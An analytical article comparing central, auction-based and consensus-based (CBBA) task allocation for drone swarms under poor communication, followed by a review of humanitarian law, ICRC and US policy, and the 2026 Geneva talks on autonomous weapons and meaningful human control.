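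Liu and Zhang argue against a permanent link over difficult ground with short-range radios, because it limits the area a swarm can cover and leaves capable rescue drones serving only as relays. Their drones work without one and exchange information when they happen to meet. In simulations with a radio range of 250 metres, they completed about 80 per cent of their tasks. Requiring the relay loses only 0.6 points when two drones are left for three missions, but the loss from a permanent link could be far greater in a large disaster area.

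*Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) describes a compromise in which drones without a task fly back towards the operator, collect new tasks and pass them on to drones further out. New tasks can then reach distant drones without an unbroken chain of relays. But an order to stop would have to be relayed by the same drones, and it might arrive after the task was finished.

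## Central planning, auctions and agreement among the drones

An allocator can run in three places. One computer can plan for every drone, a coordinator can collect bids from the drones and pick the winners, or the drones can agree on an allocation by exchanging messages. All three can use the same objective function but may produce different plans from it, and they fail in different ways when a drone or a radio link drops out.

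| | Central planner | Coordinator with bids | Drones among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mission list, weights and the state of every drone | Mission list and the drones' bids | On each drone: the mission list, its own state and its neighbours' messages |
| Messages | Status reports in, orders out | Missions out, bids in, results out | Bids or plans between neighbours, over several rounds |
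| Output | One plan | One list of winners | A separate list on each drone |
| If a node fails | Without the planner, nobody can replan | Without the coordinator, nobody can award missions | The other drones have to detect the gap and fill it |
| If a link fails | The drone keeps its old orders | The drone can't bid, or doesn't learn that it has won | Separated groups may reach different allocations |

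### One planner for the whole swarm

A central planner has all the scores in one place, so it can use an exact solver, which in the three-drone example finds the plan worth 16.4. According to Bobbio and colleagues, the drawbacks are that the planner needs consistent and complete communication with every drone, has to do all the computing, and brings down the whole system if it fails.

Even a working planner cannot distinguish a drone that has crashed from one that has only lost radio contact. If the planner reassigns the drone's mission, two drones may fly it, but if it waits, the mission may not be flown at all.

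Designers can prepare for the loss of the planner by naming successors. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms in which the central controller is one of the robots. If it is out of action, the robot with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over. Only robots with the necessary capabilities can do this, so the share of robots that have them limits the swarm's resilience.

Succession can go wrong if the controller is still flying but out of contact. Suppose A is the controller and loses contact with B and C before any drone has a mission. B takes over, plans for itself and C, and picks the 11.6-point plan in which B searches and C surveys the road. A can plan only for itself and also picks the search, where it scores 9.0, so two drones search the hills and none relays.

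Passing orders through squad leaders instead can make the swarm less vulnerable to disrupted communications, but they take longer to reach every drone as the groups grow.

### A coordinator that collects bids

In an auction, the coordinator announces the missions, and each drone bids its own estimates of how much it would add to the score. The coordinator doesn't need data on the drones' batteries or cameras, because each drone's bids already account for them.

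The result depends on how the coordinator uses the bids. Suppose it awards the missions one at a time in the commander's order of importance, starting with the search. A wins the search with 9.0, C wins the relay with 3.0, and B gets the survey for 2.4, which makes 14.4 in total. Awarding the relay first produces a better plan here, because A wins the relay with 4.8, B then wins the search with 8.0, and C gets the survey for 3.6, which makes 16.4.

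The coordinator can avoid this by putting a price on any mission that several drones bid for. At a price of zero, all three drones would gain most from the search. Once the price passes 1.4 points, C does better with the survey, and once it passes 4.2, A does better with the relay. The search remains B's best option up to a price of 5.6, so B gets it, and the result is the plan that scores 16.4. When each drone takes one mission and prices rise in small enough steps, such an auction always finds the best plan, but every step requires another round of messages.

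Auctions in large fleets can use a lot of radio bandwidth. Feng organises suitable drones into cooperating subgroups to reduce the bandwidth needed.

Losing a bid does less damage than losing the message that tells a drone it has won. If a bid is lost, the coordinator leaves that drone out, and the plan may be worse but contains no conflict. If the result is lost, the coordinator lists a winner that never sets off. Designers can require winners to confirm, and have the coordinator auction the mission again if no confirmation arrives. But if only the confirmation was lost, two drones will fly the same mission.

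### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

The consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, does without a coordinator. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed it for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Each drone keeps a list of the missions it intends to fly, called its bundle, and a table of the highest bid it has received or made for each mission, with the name of the bidder. It then goes through these steps:

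1. The drone calculates how much each mission would add to the value of its list, which is its bid. Among the missions where its bid beats the highest in its table, it adds the one with the largest gain, and it repeats this until the list is full or no such mission remains.
2. It sends its table to the drones within radio range and compares theirs with its own.
3. If another drone has bid more for a mission on its list, it gives that mission up. It also gives up every mission it added after that one, because those bids assumed that it would fly the lost mission.
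4. It returns to the first step, and the process ends when the tables stop changing.

In the three-drone example, each list has room for one mission. Suppose all three drones are within radio range of each other.

| Round | A | B | C | After comparing bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 9.0 for the search | Bids 8.0 for the search | Bids 5.0 for the search | A keeps the search |
| 2 | Keeps the search | Bids 2.4 for the survey | Bids 3.6 for the survey | C keeps the survey |
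| 3 | Keeps the search | Bids 2.4 for the relay | Keeps the survey | No conflict remains |

(B scores 2.4 on both the relay and the survey. If it bids for the relay in the second round, the drones finish one round earlier with the same result.)

The drones settle on the plan worth 15.0, which the greedy method also found. They miss the plan worth 16.4 because a bid doesn't show what else the drone could do, so the drones can't tell from the exchanged tables that A is needed more on the relay.

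### The guarantee of half the optimum

Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the scores, the drones reach a conflict-free allocation whose score is at least half the optimum. The greedy method has the same guarantee.

When each drone takes one mission, each pairing the drones settle on can rule out at most two pairings from the best plan, the one with the same drone and the one with the same mission. Neither can be worth more than the pairing that ruled it out, or its higher bid would have won. In the example, sending A to search rules out B on the search, worth 8.0, and A on the relay, worth 4.8, and neither exceeds A's 9.0. If no score is negative, the best plan can therefore be worth at most twice the drones' plan. The drones in the example did much better than this minimum, reaching 91 per cent of the optimum.

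With longer lists, the guarantee also depends on diminishing gains. If $S_i(b)$ is the score drone i expects from list b, its bid for adding mission j is

$$c_{ij}(b) = S_i(b + j) - S_i(b)$$

and for every other mission k the scores must satisfy

$$c_{ij}(b + k) \le c_{ij}(b)$$

In words, a mission must never become more valuable to a drone because the drone has taken on another one. Missions that lie close together can easily break this rule. Suppose surveying each of two roads in a distant valley is worth 4 points, and the flight there subtracts 3 points from drone D's score. D bids 1 for the first road and 4 for the second, because its first bid already accounts for the flight. Drone E is already in the valley but has a poor camera, so it would gain only 1.2 points from each road. E outbids D on the first road, which forces D to give up the second as well. D can now bid only 1 for the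 second road, so E wins that too. The result is worth 2.4 points, although D would have earned 5 by surveying both roads.

The guarantee also applies only to values calculated from the drones' own estimates. If B's camera is worse than its software assumes, the drones' assignment may achieve well over half of the predicted optimum but a much smaller share of the real one.

### When drones hold different information

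Some methods use no bids. Each drone computes a plan for the whole swarm and flies its own part, which works as long as the others compute the same plan. Bobbio and colleagues use this approach for swarms in which radio contact is burdensome or dangerous. At each time step, every drone can solve its own copy of the problem, even if only some drones have learned of an event.

A single missing message can make the copies differ. Suppose B's camera fogs up and its chance of finding the patrol drops from 0.8 to 0.6, but the update never reaches A. In B's copy, the best plan is now for A to search and B to relay, while in A's copy it is still for B to search and A to relay. Both drones fly to the ridge to relay and neither looks for the patrol, although each has solved its own copy of the problem correctly.

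CBBA avoids this failure because the drones compare bids and don't need the same data. B would bid 6.0 for the search, A would win it with 9.0, and the drones would settle on the plan worth 15.0, which is now the best one. Choi and colleagues report that their allocations stay free of conflicts when the drones have different information about the situation.

Bids take time to spread through the swarm. In a chain of ten drones, a bid from one end takes nine exchanges to reach the other, where it may prompt a new bid that has to travel back. Meanwhile, two drones can hold the same mission. If drones set off before the tables stop changing, they may waste battery charge on missions they then lose.

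A failed drone is a harder case for CBBA, because its bids stay in the other drones' tables. If A crashes after winning the search, its bid of 9.0 continues to block B's 8.0. Designers can make the drones delete the bids of any drone that has been silent for a set time, but if that time is too short, they will duplicate the missions of drones that are merely out of range. In the basic algorithm, B still won't bid for the search after A's bid is deleted, because the relay already fills B's list, until something causes it to empty that list. If B and C start again, they reach the plan worth 11.6. Otherwise they carry on with the relay and the survey, worth 6.0, and nobody does the search, which is the most important mission.

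Missions that need several drones can also end in deadlock. One drone may wait at the northern beacon for a partner that is waiting for it at the southern one. Bobbio and colleagues design their method to prevent this under what they call fairly mild conditions.

### What lost messages do in simulation

The basic version of CBBA requires all the drones to bid and compare bids in sync, which is rarely possible on real radio networks. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends a version for drones that send and receive at different times. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tests asynchronous CBBA against other distributed methods.

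In one experiment, four simulated robots had to divide ten places among themselves before moving. An allocation counted as complete if every place appeared exactly once, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. Out of 100 attempts, the methods achieved:

| Method | Complete, no loss | Stable, no loss | Complete, half of messages lost | Stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
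| Asynchronous CBBA | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance impact (robots compare how much each place adds to a route) | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm on each robot | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| HIPC (robots predict their teammates' plans, then compare) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA (each robot solves the whole assignment itself) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The test conditions made the perfect scores in the last two rows easier to achieve. Both methods have each robot work out what the others will do, and in this experiment all the robots stood still and started with the same correct data. DMCHBA also sent no allocation messages, so message loss could not affect its score.

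In the more realistic test, the robots moved and replanned while messages went missing. Completion reports could now get lost, so robots visited places that a teammate had already dealt with. Averaged over 24 kinds of poor communication, HIPC made about 1.4 unnecessary visits per ten-place mission and DMCHBA about 1.7, when set to keep the longest route short. At 40 per cent loss, DMCHBA's longest route was only about 13 per cent longer than with perfect communication. A repeat visit to a road does little harm, but a repeat delivery of scarce medicine could leave another village without any.

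These results support the claim that a distributed swarm can keep working over a poor network, but they do not show that it works better than a central planner, because the study did not include one. The simulation also never dropped collision-avoidance messages.

Poor communication also changes which settings work best. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), the robots could plan between 1 and 12 places ahead. On a perfect network, asynchronous CBBA needed the least total travel with lists of up to 12 places. With a quarter of messages lost, lists of 2 were best, and keeping the limit at 12 increased total travel by 14 per cent and the longest route by 30 per cent. Lott and Honary suggest that long lists leave more outdated claims for the robots to sort out. HIPC still did best with long lists. The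 study used only one level of random loss, whereas jamming may cut many links at once, so a team that expects jamming would have to test for it separately.

Distributed methods can also add to the congestion that causes messages to be lost. Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* that CBBA requires continuous communication. Their version sends messages in response to events, and in simulation it sent up to 52 per cent fewer messages than CBBA. They also show mathematically that its solutions are as good as CBBA's.

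### DLR's comparison of the architectures

A commander also needs to understand the swarm and intervene in what it does. In their DLR paper, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich include this under "human integration" when rating three architectures for missions where failure would have severe consequences. In the hybrid architecture, a central node makes the mission-level decisions and the drones handle low-level behaviour.

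| Architecture | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Human integration, predictability, adaptability, efficiency | Communication robustness and fault tolerance, both assuming backups and a mesh network | None |
| Decentralised | Communication robustness, fault tolerance | Efficiency | Human integration, predictability, adaptability |
| Hybrid | Communication robustness, fault tolerance, adaptability, efficiency | Predictability | Human integration |

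These ratings are the authors' qualitative judgements, which they say reflect trends in earlier comparisons and case analyses. They report no experiment of their own with operators. They say in their abstract that central architectures with backup command nodes and mesh networks outperform the alternatives "across all metrics", but in the table they rate central control, even with those additions, below both alternatives on fault tolerance and communication robustness.

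Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich argue for central control because the decisions are made in one place. An operator can deal with the central node instead of many machines, and the node holds the full context needed to explain a plan. In a decentralised swarm, operators struggle to understand and influence the drones' combined behaviour in real time. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich therefore consider such a swarm poorly suited to continuous supervision, and they call being in the loop "virtually impossible". Operators can still set limits beforehand and review the swarm's actions afterwards.

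Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also find a trade-off between predictability and resilience in their own ranking of swarm architectures. This agreement adds limited support, since the DLR paper cites their UNIDIR study and both rankings are matters of judgement. The two papers differ on speed. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect commands to take effect faster when an operator addresses the whole swarm at once, without a controller translating them for each drone. According to the DLR paper, a central planner should adapt faster, because changing a decentralised swarm's behaviour often means changing the rules on every drone. Both could be right, since sending an order the drones are already programmed to carry out is different from giving them a new kind of behaviour.

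The low rating for hybrid control is the hardest to accept. If a central node decides which drone gets which mission, an officer can review that decision as she could under central control. The paper says only that human integration is "more difficult" in a hybrid than under central control, which would fit a medium rating equally well. It also proposes delegated decision-making and local autonomy on the drones as remedies for the weaknesses of central control, so the central design it recommends is partly a hybrid.

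### Distribution under jamming and the loss of drones

Backup planners work well against independent breakdowns but are much less useful against jamming, because interference on the frequencies that a planner and its backup share can cut off both. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that connectivity is particularly challenging in hostile environments, both within the swarm and between the swarm and its operators.

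Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich concede that drones which can operate without an external authority may be desirable in such conditions. They argue that the disadvantages for human oversight and optimisation cancel out this benefit in mission-critical operations. That is too general. If the link to the planner fails while B is still in touch with C, the two drones can agree that B will take over A's search. Under strictly central control, they would continue with their old orders or return home. For a search in freezing weather, with limits already in place, letting them reassign the work may be the better choice. For a mission involving force, the loss of oversight counts for much more. (Which decisions the drones may make without a link to people is a question of authority as well as engineering.)

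Distributed planning helps most when the drones lose contact with the base but can still reach each other. If jamming also blocks messages between them, a method that depends on agreement loses much of its advantage, as the asynchronous CBBA results suggest. The drones can then follow their existing plans or work out each other's choices from increasingly outdated data.

It therefore makes sense to allocate missions centrally while the link holds and to let the drones repair the plan locally when the link fails. The difficulty is handing control back once the link returns. The central planner must receive the drones' changes before it issues new orders, or it will assign missions that they have already completed or swapped.

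### What a commander can review

A central planner produces the whole plan before any drone acts on it. The software can display the plan, an officer can change or reject it, and the drones can wait for the approved version. Afterwards, if the planner is built to give reproducible results, investigators can run it again on the stored inputs and check that it produces the same plan.

A distributed allocation may never exist in one place, because each drone holds its own list, and the lists may be inconsistent at any given moment. To check whether allocations were complete, Lott and Honary's simulator used an outside observer that could read every robot's route at the end of each round. While the simulated robots were moving, their lists did not have to cover all the remaining places. A commander in the field has no such observer, only reports that the drones sent at different times, which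 may be out of date.

Designers can still build in an approval step. The drones can bid while on the ground and within radio range, one of them can collect the finished lists, and the commander can review the combined plan. Each drone then flies only the missions in the approved copy. The phrase "virtually impossible" is therefore too strong for a first allocation. It better describes replanning in flight, when the drones would have to stop bidding and use up battery charge while they waited for an answer. And if one drone changes its list after the commander has approved the plan, the drones are no longer following the plan she approved.

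To reconstruct a distributed decision, investigators need the mission list, the scores, and records of which messages reached each drone and in what order. They need the message records, some of which may be on a drone that crashed, because the same bids can lead to a different allocation if one message goes missing.

Limits set beforehand are easier to keep, provided that each drone can check them alone. A drone can obey a ban on flying over the town even when it has no contact with the others, but a limit on the whole swarm can be exceeded when drones lose contact. Suppose the commander allows a total of 0.02 expected injuries and the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate. Each group can plan one flight over the town at 0.02 and be within the limit according to its own data, although the total is 0.04. The commander can prevent this by dividing the allowance among the drones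 before take-off, but then a drone that needs more than its share can't use another drone's unused share.

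## What law and policy require of the people in command

A commander who approves an allocation, or lets the drones compute one among themselves, remains responsible for any attack that results. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people, not software. A lawyer reviewing a plan therefore wants to know who judged the attack lawful, when, and on what information.

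Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the central rules also bind states as customary law. Three of them matter most for assigning missions:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. (Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.) An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
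- Proportionality, the rule behind the dispute over pricing civilian harm: the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it proves unlawful. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

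The diplomats who wrote these rules did not have allocators in mind, but each duty affects particular allocation decisions.

| Duty | Allocation decisions it touches |
|---|---|
| Attack only lawful targets | What goes on the mission list, how precisely each entry identifies its object, and how long the entry stays valid |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Which drone goes, by what route and when, since each can change the expected harm |
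| Verify the target | Whether a drone with a suitable camera is free to look first |
| Choose the least harmful means | Which of several capable drones takes the mission |
| Choose the least dangerous objective | How the allocator ranks missions of similar value |
| Call off an unlawful attack | Whether an order to stop can reach the drone in time |

An allocator comes closest to taking over a legal duty when it chooses the means of attack, for example when an operator picks the target and the swarm picks the drone. If the allocator's formula rewards only early arrival, it will choose a faster drone even when a slower one would put fewer people at risk, and nobody will have made the comparison of risk that the law requires.

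### Missions that involve no force

Most of these duties apply only to attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Surveying a flooded road or relaying radio traffic is not an attack, so the allocator can move drones between such missions without anyone verifying a target or weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including a survey flight over a town.

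The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, also separates the use of force from other functions. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself. It also excludes decision-support systems, which include any allocator that only makes proposals to an officer.

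Missions that use no force can still affect whether a later attack is lawful, because reconnaissance supplies the information used to verify targets. Commanders must do everything "feasible" to verify a target, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. One such consideration is how many reconnaissance drones the commander can spare, which the allocator helps to determine.

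Suppose one camera drone is free and two missions need it. One is a second look at an object that an analyst has provisionally identified as a military objective, with a weight of 3, and the other is a road survey, with a weight of 4. If the drone would do both equally well, the allocator sends it to the road. If an attack then relied on the first identification alone, the target would have been verified less thoroughly because of two numbers that somebody chose for planning. The staff could hardly claim that no drone was available. It would be safer to make the second look a condition of the attack, so that verification does not depend on the weights.

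The same goes for a relay that carries the order to call off an attack.

### What verification demands

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty of verification into four activities in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the law permits an attack on the kind of object the information describes, and confirms that the object about to be attacked is the one described. Sari calls the last activity individuation.

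Commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, but they do not have to guarantee that it is one. One of the ICRC's early drafts would have required attackers to ensure that every target was a military objective. Governments rejected this as unrealistic and required only what is feasible. A commander who checks properly and is still mistaken has therefore not necessarily broken the rule.

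Responsibility can extend well down the chain of command. When governments negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these precautions. The prevailing view is now closer to the British military manual, under which responsibility runs from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Responsibility depends on whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. A staff officer who sets the weights for missions involving force may well count as one of the attack's planners, although no court appears to have considered the point.

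States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Under Norway's manual, it must be more likely than not that the target is lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, an attacker with even slight doubt should seek more information, a standard that many lawyers consider unworkable in war. In Sari's view, no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger to others if the identification is wrong. A programmer who makes the allocator reject identifications below 80 per cent confidence therefore cannot cite the law as the source of that number.

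Verification also goes out of date. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists as information changes, and gives the example of a headquarters that is no longer a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it, and the Norwegian manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. An allocator therefore cannot simply keep a mission involving force on its list until a drone becomes free. If replanning delays the mission or transfers it to another drone, the earlier verification may no longer be enough.

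### Sari's argument about activation

Verification is fairly straightforward when a person has picked out one object before launch, but difficult when the mission list describes only a kind of object and the machines have to find one.

Sari first describes how armed forces select targets. In NATO's procedure, political leaders approve the kinds of target that staff may consider. The staff collect intelligence on possible targets, check its quality and assess with legal advisers whether an attack would be lawful. Commanders then rank the candidates and approve a final list. The unit carrying out the attack must positively identify the object just before it acts. Sari finds no system that automates this whole process. An autonomous weapon is likely to take over only the last part, in which it would search an area for objects that match a profile written by people and pick the individual object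 to attack.

He then argues that verification concerns the individual object. The Protocol requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. International judges have reasoned similarly. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals chamber would not accept the military character of whole zones as proof that attacks there were lawful, and looked at who had been targeted in particular incidents.

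If both steps are right, nobody can complete the verification when the weapon is activated, because the system has not yet found a particular object to verify. The operator can decide in advance which category of target is lawful and how closely an object must match it.

How much of the legal work the machine does depends on the task. Sari first considers a system that searches an area for active air-defence radars and compares each signal with a stored library. The signal itself defines the category of target, so the machine has little to interpret. His other example is a system that recognises several kinds of vehicle by their appearance, ranks the ones it finds and divides its attack among them. It must rely on visual features that stand in for the legally relevant facts, and those features can be misleading. An allocator also ranks objects and divides an attack among them, so adding one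 to such a system increases the machine's share of the legal work.

Other precautions then have to wait too, because nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage while the target's surroundings are unknown, or choose the least dangerous of several objectives before the system has found them. Sari sees three ways to meet these duties after launch. The system can send its information to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, although Sari shares the doubts about whether current AI can judge proportionality. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which demands less of the technology but greatly limits what the system can do.

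### The ICRC's position

The ICRC reaches a different conclusion about timing because it starts from who must judge whether an attack is lawful. It holds that humans must make that judgement themselves, though machines may carry out technical tasks. Since nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, humans must make the judgement before activation, which the ICRC treats as the start of every attack the weapon later makes.

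The commander has to assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes during that time. According to the ICRC, she can do this only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and surroundings. It considers the task difficult, if not impossible, when the targets are people, who may surrender or be wounded between activation and strike, or objects that are military only because of how they are being used. That leaves mainly objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars.

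The ICRC is especially doubtful about complex swarms, whose combined behaviour may be predictable only as a set of probabilities. It concludes that such a swarm, if it relies on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful under existing law. But a central planner that gives reproducible results from a fixed list of identified objects is not unpredictable in this sense. The concern applies more to drones that find their own targets and redistribute them over a poor network.

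Sari objects that the ICRC's position undermines itself. If only people may make the legal determinations, and one of those determinations is impossible until the system has found an object, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. Sari therefore rejects the premise that only people may make the determinations. The Protocol specifies who bears the duty of verification, but in his reading it does not prevent those people from using a machine to carry it out. They must do the checking themselves where they can feasibly do it better than the machine. If human involvement would delay an attack so long that almost no military advantage remained, a machine could perform all four activities, provided that it met the legal standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

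The objection is a good one, but the two positions differ less in practice than it suggests. In a stretch of open sea with no civilian vessels, a commander can be fairly sure before launch that anything matching the profile of a warship is one. She has not verified each object individually, as Sari requires, but there is little left to judge about each one. The positions lead to different results where civilian and military objects are mixed. The ICRC would rule out autonomous weapons there, whereas Sari would allow them if the machine verifies targets well enough. He offers no evidence that any current machine does, and his doubts about automated proportionality suggest that he would rarely allow them for now.

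In the ICRC's view, if a swarm can replan in flight, the commander's assessment before launch must already cover every target it could later take on. In Sari's view, when a target changes in flight, somebody or something must verify the new target and assess the danger to civilians again. An allocator that only moves a drone to the next high-scoring target on its list meets neither requirement.

### Meaningful human control

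Much of the public debate is about a broader standard than these rules, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes control in name only. Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The group later called for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability.

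Moyes also wanted control over individual attacks. Sari quotes his argument that programming a machine to identify and attack objectives without human legal judgement about each one would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". A commander who approves a category of targets for an afternoon would not meet this standard, even if she chose the category carefully.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give human control three purposes. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. A court should be able to hold someone responsible if the law is broken. And decisions about people's lives should come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. They would let the required degree of control vary between weapons and uses,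 with strict control as the default until states agree on something less.

Human control can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Suppose an officer has ten seconds to approve each allocation and no access to the information behind it. Investigators can identify her from her signature, but she could not have noticed a mistake, and it is doubtful whether she made a moral decision at all. It would also be unfair to hold her responsible.

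The standard for human control has no agreed definition. In June 2026, the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons circulated a draft that calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control but does not require constant direct control. The level would depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. According to Sari, several delegations objected that the idea was too vague and did not clearly reflect existing law. He supports the principle but points out that the draft does not specify which tasks a machine may perform. A clause on "assessment of legal obligations by a human" may mean either that a person must make each legal assessment or only that a person must be responsible for it.

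### United States policy

In the United States, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not be in the loop for every attack, because judgement can come earlier than control, for example when a commander decides where and when to use a weapon whose behaviour she understands. This standard is therefore easier to satisfy than Moyes's version of meaningful human control. American officials defend "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, arguing that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon.

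The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, but counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only the "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A system can therefore count as semi-autonomous if an operator designates a group of objects and allocation software decides which drone goes to which one. The June draft in the United Nations talks has a similar exclusion for attacks in which people determine "the specific target or group of targets".

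The scope of this exclusion depends on what counts as a "group". Five vehicles that an analyst has marked on an image are clearly a specific group. "All vehicles of this type in the valley" looks more like a category, because a person or machine still has to find its members. A draft that left this distinction unclear could exempt a swarm in which the machines do most of the selecting. Some delegations at the Geneva talks also worry that a system could fall outside the definition because a person rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update to the American definitions, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

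The directive is due for revision. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early November. Until it does, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

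The Pentagon's revised doctrine on selecting targets, approved in April 2026 without an announcement, also points towards greater autonomy. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter on the future envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter says the speed of future warfare may even require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

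A Pentagon official asked about the revision told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing present systems and the chapter is about future ones. But the official did not say which decisions are critical. Choosing the target would surely count, but choosing which drone to send or replacing one that has failed might not, even though either can change the danger to civilians.

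### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

The treaty's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The mandate does not commit states to adopt one. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to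 develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Many governments wanted the UN talks on autonomous weapons to lead to binding rules. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. According to Guardian reporting relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), more than 100 states favoured a treaty, and Ukraine, which is using drones on a huge scale, supported a protocol or was at least open to one. The Guardian also describes Russia as drawing out the talks to prevent stricter limits. The United States opposed binding rules too.

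Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

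The conference changed nothing immediately for commanders. Existing law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The new process probably can't produce an agreed text before 2028, and even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accept it.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC, Guterres and a large group of states want new binding rules, as do Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots. They mainly argue for acting soon, because states will find wider uses of autonomous weapons harder to give up once those uses are established. Armed forces still mostly use the weapons against military objects in places without civilians, often under human supervision, but the ICRC sees a trend towards more kinds of target and surroundings. In a joint statement before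 the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three campaigning organisations also warned of unlawful killings and weaker accountability.

The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. They first restricted landmines, and banned them fully only after many civilians had been harmed. The comparison has limits, because a blinding laser is a fairly distinct device, whereas autonomy is a function that a software update could add to an ordinary drone. An inspector might find that a lawful swarm and a prohibited one have the same aircraft and allocator and differ only in their mission lists.

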